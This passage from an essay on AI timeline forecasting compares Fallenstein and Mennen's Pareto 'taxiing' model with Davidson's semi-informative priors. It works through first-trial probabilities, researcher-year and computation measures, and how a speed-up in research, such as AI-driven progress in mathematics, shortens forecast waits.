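Ord's essay, written earlier in 2026, raises the possibility that taxiing will hardly happen. Ord thinks the uncertainty about timing is very unlikely to go away until the events happen, partly because AGI has no sharp boundary. Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks distinct from far away but has no clear edge for hikers walking into it, and thinks it is already debatable whether AI has entered the cloud. People who disagree about where AGI starts may never share a clear idea of how far away it is.

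### The model's forecast from 2026

If taxiing has not begun, *T* is now 73 and the median further wait is 73 years, so the median start date is the end of 2099. The chance that taxiing begins is 1.4% in the next year and 12% in the next decade.

These numbers are very hard to accept after METR's assessment. Even someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive in 2027 has detailed evidence about how quickly AI is improving and how much of the research it can do. The formula was meant for someone who knew little except how long people had been trying. Forecasters in late 2026 know much more than that, but they still lack the clear idea that would count as taxiing, and they can't use what they know in the model.

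The shape of the distribution has held up better than its scale. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, about 12 years away, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. A Pareto distribution with α = 1 and *T* = 12 has a median of 12 years and an 80% interval from 1.3 to 108. Ord reached his figures by judgment, and for a different event, but the upper half of his forecast is almost the same as the formula's. He also argues that nearly everyone's forecast should have this skewed form, with an early peak and a long tail. On that view, the evidence since 2013 has made the expected wait much shorter but left it about as uncertain in proportion to its length.

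### What a single outcome can show

Under the model, taxiing had an 18% chance of beginning by 2026, or about one in six, and an 82% chance of not beginning by then. Neither outcome would be surprising enough to refute the model.

Whether taxiing has begun by 2026 can still be evidence for or against the model relative to a rival. The normal distribution with a median of 60 years and a standard deviation of 20 gave taxiing only a 0.9% chance by then. If taxiing has begun, that favours the Pareto distribution with α = 1 over the normal distribution by about 19:1. If it has not, that favours the normal distribution by only about 1.2:1. An exponential distribution with the same median gave 14%, so taxiing by 2026 would favour the Pareto distribution over it by just 1.3:1. The exponents are nearly as hard to tell apart. Taxiing by 2026 would favour α = 2 over α = 1 by 1.8:1, and no taxiing by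 then would favour α = 1 by 1.2:1.

People disagree about whether taxiing has begun, which weakens even these ratios, because a forecaster who is unsure has to average over both possibilities. Testing the model properly would require many problems that people had worked on for decades, with a record of when they first understood how much work was left. If the model with α = 1 were right about such problems, about 18% of those that had gone 60 years without that understanding would reach it in the next 13 years.

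## Objections to forecasting from elapsed time, and later models

A forecaster who applied the α = 1 formula in 1957, one year after the Dartmouth workshop, would have given taxiing a 50% chance of beginning within the next year. With *T* = 1 and *t* = 1, the chance is 1/(1 + 1). Other exponents don't help much, since α = 1/2 gives 29% and α = 2 gives 75%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objects that Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto distribution makes success in the second year, after one year of failure, exactly as likely as success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure. Davidson thinks the first chance should be much lower, because even before anyone had tried to build AGI, people had good reason to expect it to be hard. Laplace's rule also makes early success too likely, giving AGI a 50% chance in the first year of effort and a 91% chance within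 the first ten.

A forecaster who starts out far too optimistic, and then learns only that AGI has not arrived, will still be too optimistic decades later. Davidson's shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, gives the example of a new building that has stood for a month. People would not guess that it will last about another month, because they know that buildings usually stand for years.

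In his objection, Davidson describes the Pareto distribution as covering the time until AGI, but Fallenstein and Mennen applied it to taxiing. Elsewhere in his report he describes their approach correctly and recommends it for events with clear precursors, such as the colonisation of Mars. Nobody will found a large Martian colony next year, but signs of when one will be founded could appear at any time. The objection is weaker against taxiing, which requires only understanding, not a working machine. Still, it is hard to defend a 50% chance that the researchers of 1957 would work out within a year how much progress AGI needed.

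Davidson accepts the Pareto form when the wait has lasted much longer than people first expected, because past failure is then the main reason for doubt. He also credits Fallenstein and Mennen with an argument against the normal distribution, under which a forecaster becomes more confident of success next year with each year of failure, which would be absurd after 500 years. So the disagreement is mainly about whether 60 years was long enough for the Pareto form to apply.

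### Adding years to the wait

Davidson's repair is to choose the chance of success in the first year of effort, which he calls the first-trial probability, instead of accepting Laplace's 1/2. If it is 1/*m*, the chance of success in the next year after *n* years of failure is 1/(*m* + *n*). For AGI by the end of 2036, seen from the end of 2020, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Counting from 1956, there have been 64 years of failure. Under Laplace's rule *m* is 2, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66.
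2. The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 16/81, or 20%.
3. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the product is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which leaves 363/379. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 16/379, or 4%.

The Pareto formula with α = 1 gives the same 4% if *T* is 363 years instead of 64. Davidson's repair therefore has the same effect as adding 299 years of failure before the Dartmouth workshop. In general, it adds *m* − 1 years to the elapsed time, as the constant *b* did in the derivation from an unknown hazard rate.

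| First-trial probability | Years added to *T* | AGI by 2036 | Median further wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 20% | 65 years |
| 1/50 | 49 | 12% | 113 years |
| 1/100 | 99 | 9% | 163 years |
| 1/300 | 299 | 4% | 363 years |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.5% | 1,063 years |

With 299 added years, the real elapsed time has little influence, since 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The exponent, which Davidson calls the number of "virtual successes", also matters much less than in Fallenstein and Mennen's model. With the first-trial probability held at 1/300, raising the exponent from 1/2 to 2 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 3.6% to 4.7%.

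The repair would also weaken the paper's case for short-term strategies, because adding 299 years to *T* = 60 cuts the chance of an event within ten years of 2013 from 14% to 2.7%. But Davidson chose the 299 years for AGI. Taxiing would normally come earlier, so its first-trial probability should be higher and fewer years should be added. Choosing the number would require knowing how long research fields usually take to understand how much work remains, but Davidson's historical examples are about finished achievements.

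### Where the 1/300 comes from

Davidson compares AGI with four groups of past or prospective achievements. He gives most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was openly trying to build. He lists 11 successes across science and technology, with a median completion time of 75 years. That median would imply a first-trial probability of about 1/76, but his conservative estimate is 1/300, because a list of successes leaves out the failures and AGI may be unusually ambitious. This estimate gives AGI a 25% chance of being developed within the first century of effort.

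Two of the other groups suggest upper limits. Davidson counts only two developments that transformed work and society as AGI might, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Assuming that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing quickly, he puts the limit at about 1/130. The second group is other transformative technologies that scientists are now pursuing. Giving each of them a high annual chance would mean predicting far more breakthroughs than usually happen, which suggests a limit of about 1/100. Davidson gives the least weight to the last group, famous mathematical conjectures, which suggests 1/170.

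He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, while calling all four arguments fairly weak. The resulting forecasts for 2036 run from 1.5% to 9%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated guide to the framework, says that the choice of comparison groups makes a really big difference to the conclusions. (The guide also gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually his resulting forecast for 2036.)

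One might object that a "first trial" has no clear meaning, since nobody made one distinct attempt at AGI in 1957 that could have succeeded or failed. Using a year as the unit is also arbitrary and, as with the two seismologists, it changes the forecast from Laplace's rule. Counting months instead raises the chance of AGI in the first decade from 91% to 99%. Davidson avoids this problem by estimating the chance of success over a long period and working backwards. A forecaster who thinks AGI had a 10% chance of being developed in the field's first 20 years can divide those years into months or days and get practically the same forecast.

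1/300 is therefore easier to judge as a claim about the first century than about 1957. Taken literally, it makes the first year the most likely year for AGI to arrive, which Davidson admits is unrealistic. He tested a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, so the annual chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. To compare the models fairly, he kept the chance of AGI in the first century the same. The chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability had moved from the early years to later ones.

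That result depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Suppose the forecaster knows that three are missing, that people have tried and failed at each since 1956, and that success at one doesn't change the odds of success at the others. Even with Laplace's optimistic first-trial probability of 1/2 for each, the chance of completing all three by 2036 is 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one is missing. By 2120 the chances are 22% for all three and 61% for one. Independence is a strong assumption, since a discovery that solves one problem in AI often helps with others. But the example shows that even a little knowledge of the remaining work can greatly change a forecast from elapsed time.

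### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, but the formula gives both years equal weight. Davidson therefore also measures the wait for AGI in researcher-years, each equal to one person's work for a year.

Replacing years with researcher-years in Laplace's rule sharply raises the probability of AGI by 2036, to 71%, because the rule gives even odds of success by the time total effort has doubled, which takes only a few years in a fast-growing field. Ord's result for exponentially growing hazards has the same cause. Davidson rejects this measure because it assumes that the millionth researcher-year is as likely to produce AGI as the thousandth, although later discoveries usually take more work. It also concentrates most of the probability in a period of about 20 years, which seems too confident for someone who doesn't know whether AGI needs a thousand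 times more work or a million.

Instead, he counts each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. A field that grows at a steady percentage rate then has the same number of trials every year. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, and Davidson takes a field growing at that rate as typical. His preferred source suggests 11% for AI, based on the number of published papers. AI therefore gets through about two and a half typical years of progress in each calendar year:

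- The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 typical years.
- The 16 years to 2036 count as about 40.
- With 299 added years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8%.

This is double the figure for calendar years. But the same change makes no difference in Fallenstein and Mennen's original formula, which adds no years. The past and future waits grow by the same factor, so 40/(159 + 40) is still 20%. Steady growth in effort is a serious objection to their model only if each researcher-year counts equally, or if growth speeds up after the forecast.

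Davidson's other measure is the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To convert computation into research effort, he uses an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for one image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. The computation needed therefore halved about five and a half times while total researcher-years roughly doubled. He concludes that a 1% increase in research is equivalent to about a 5% increase in computation.

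He also tries two biological comparisons. One assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time developers use as much computation on one system as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he estimates at 10^24 operations. The other uses the computation performed by nervous systems throughout evolution, which he estimates at 10^41 operations, or 10^17 times as many.

Combining these approaches, Davidson gets a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. The figure is higher mainly because he expected computation to become about 100 times cheaper between 2020 and 2036 and developers to spend much more on it. His assumptions for the cost of the most expensive system in 2036 ranged from $100 million to $100 billion.

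For an overall forecast, he starts with 30% weight on each of the three measures and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduces the weight of any model that had predicted AGI by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He says he chose the weights by intuition.

The possibility that AGI is impossible is another reason to doubt very optimistic starting points. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and, if it is possible, a 1/10 chance of success on the first trial. By 2020, the failure to build AGI has raised the chance that it is impossible to 67%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, that chance rises only to 23%, which Davidson finds much more believable.

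### Evidence other than the wait

Researchers know much more about AI than how long people have worked on it. If they can measure how far a project has come and how quickly it is advancing, they can extrapolate its completion date, and the time already spent hardly matters. Davidson gives the number of transistors on a chip as an example of a quantity that suits this method. His own framework leaves out such evidence. He lists this as a weakness and accepts that some people consider that evidence the most important.

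Davidson defends the framework as a starting point. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only annual reports on the resources going into AI and the news that AGI had not arrived. That person's forecast is a prior, to be updated on all other evidence. In 2021, the limited abilities of existing systems were a reason to lower the probability of AGI in the next few years. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 reduces Davidson's central estimate of its probability by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Surveys of experts and Cotra's estimates of the computation AGI might need were reasons to raise the longer-term probabilities.

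Updates of this kind can easily outweigh the prior. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* gives transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100. Transformative AI is not quite the same as Davidson's AGI, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. The lower bound for 2036 is a little above his 8%. Moving from his 20% for 2100 to two-thirds would take evidence eight times as likely if AGI arrives this century as if it doesn't.

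Fallenstein and Mennen's model can be updated in the same way. If a forecaster thinks METR's findings are five times as likely if taxiing begins within the next decade as if it doesn't, the model's 12% chance for that decade rises to 41%. The hard part is estimating this ratio, which the formula takes as an input.

The objection from trends is also less damaging because they forecast taxiing rather than AGI itself. If a trend reliably showed how much progress remained, taxiing would already have begun and would no longer need forecasting.

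Some evidence is difficult to combine with a heavy-tailed prior. Suppose a forecaster knows that AGI needs more than 10^20 operations, is 90% sure that it needs no more than 10^40, and treats each tenfold increase as one trial. Under Davidson's framework, leaving only 10% of the probability above 10^40 means putting more than half of it below 10^23. Davidson recommends a different distribution for anyone with a believable upper limit, such as one that gives each tenfold increase the same probability.

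### Unsolved problems in mathematics

According to Davidson, AI Impacts found that a notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. If this chance stays the same however long a conjecture has been open, the times to solution follow an exponential distribution, and half of all conjectures would be solved within about 118 years. Under a Pareto distribution with α = 1, a conjecture still open after ten years would have a 1 in 11 chance of being solved in the next year, and this chance would fall to 1 in 170 only after about 170 years.

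A single average rate isn't enough to tell the two distributions apart. Conjectures of very different difficulty could produce the same average, with the easy ones resolved early and the hard ones remaining open. One would have to compare the annual chance of resolution for conjectures that have been open for 10 years with the chance for those open for 100.

Davidson uses 1 in 170 as the probability of success on the first trial, and in his model the chance per trial falls as failures accumulate. This gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036, whereas a constant rate of 1 in 170 would give 9%. For 2100, the figures are 25% and 38%, so the choice of distribution matters more for longer forecasts.

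Recent events in mathematics raise a different difficulty. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post of December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. At a rate of 1 in 170 per year, 100 problems would yield about one solution every 20 months. The two sets of problems were selected differently, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly hundredfold gap.

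Forecasting from a problem's age assumes that people will keep working on it about as effectively as before. If they suddenly become *k* times as effective, each future year is equivalent to *k* past years. With α = 1, the chance that the problem stays open for *t* more years then becomes *T*/(*T* + *kt*), and the median further wait drops from *T* to *T*/*k*.

For a problem that has been open for 100 years, the original formula gives a 0.5% chance of a solution in the next six months. If mathematicians and their tools become 100 times as effective, the chance rises to 33%. This happens to be close to djbinder's count. However, the real problems differ in age, and AI will not have sped up work on all of them equally.

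Age is still somewhat informative after such a change. If the speed-up is the same for both, a problem open for 200 years should take about twice as long to solve as one open for 100. But the forecaster can no longer turn age into a date without knowing *k*, which the forecaster can't learn from the earlier record.

The same could happen with taxiing. If AI research now advances twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models on well-defined tasks, the median wait from 2026 falls from 73 years to about 37. A tenfold speed-up would reduce it to about 7. These figures apply only if people also get faster at working out how much progress remains. The sharp revisions to AGI forecasts during 2026 suggest that rapid progress can make this harder, at least for a while.
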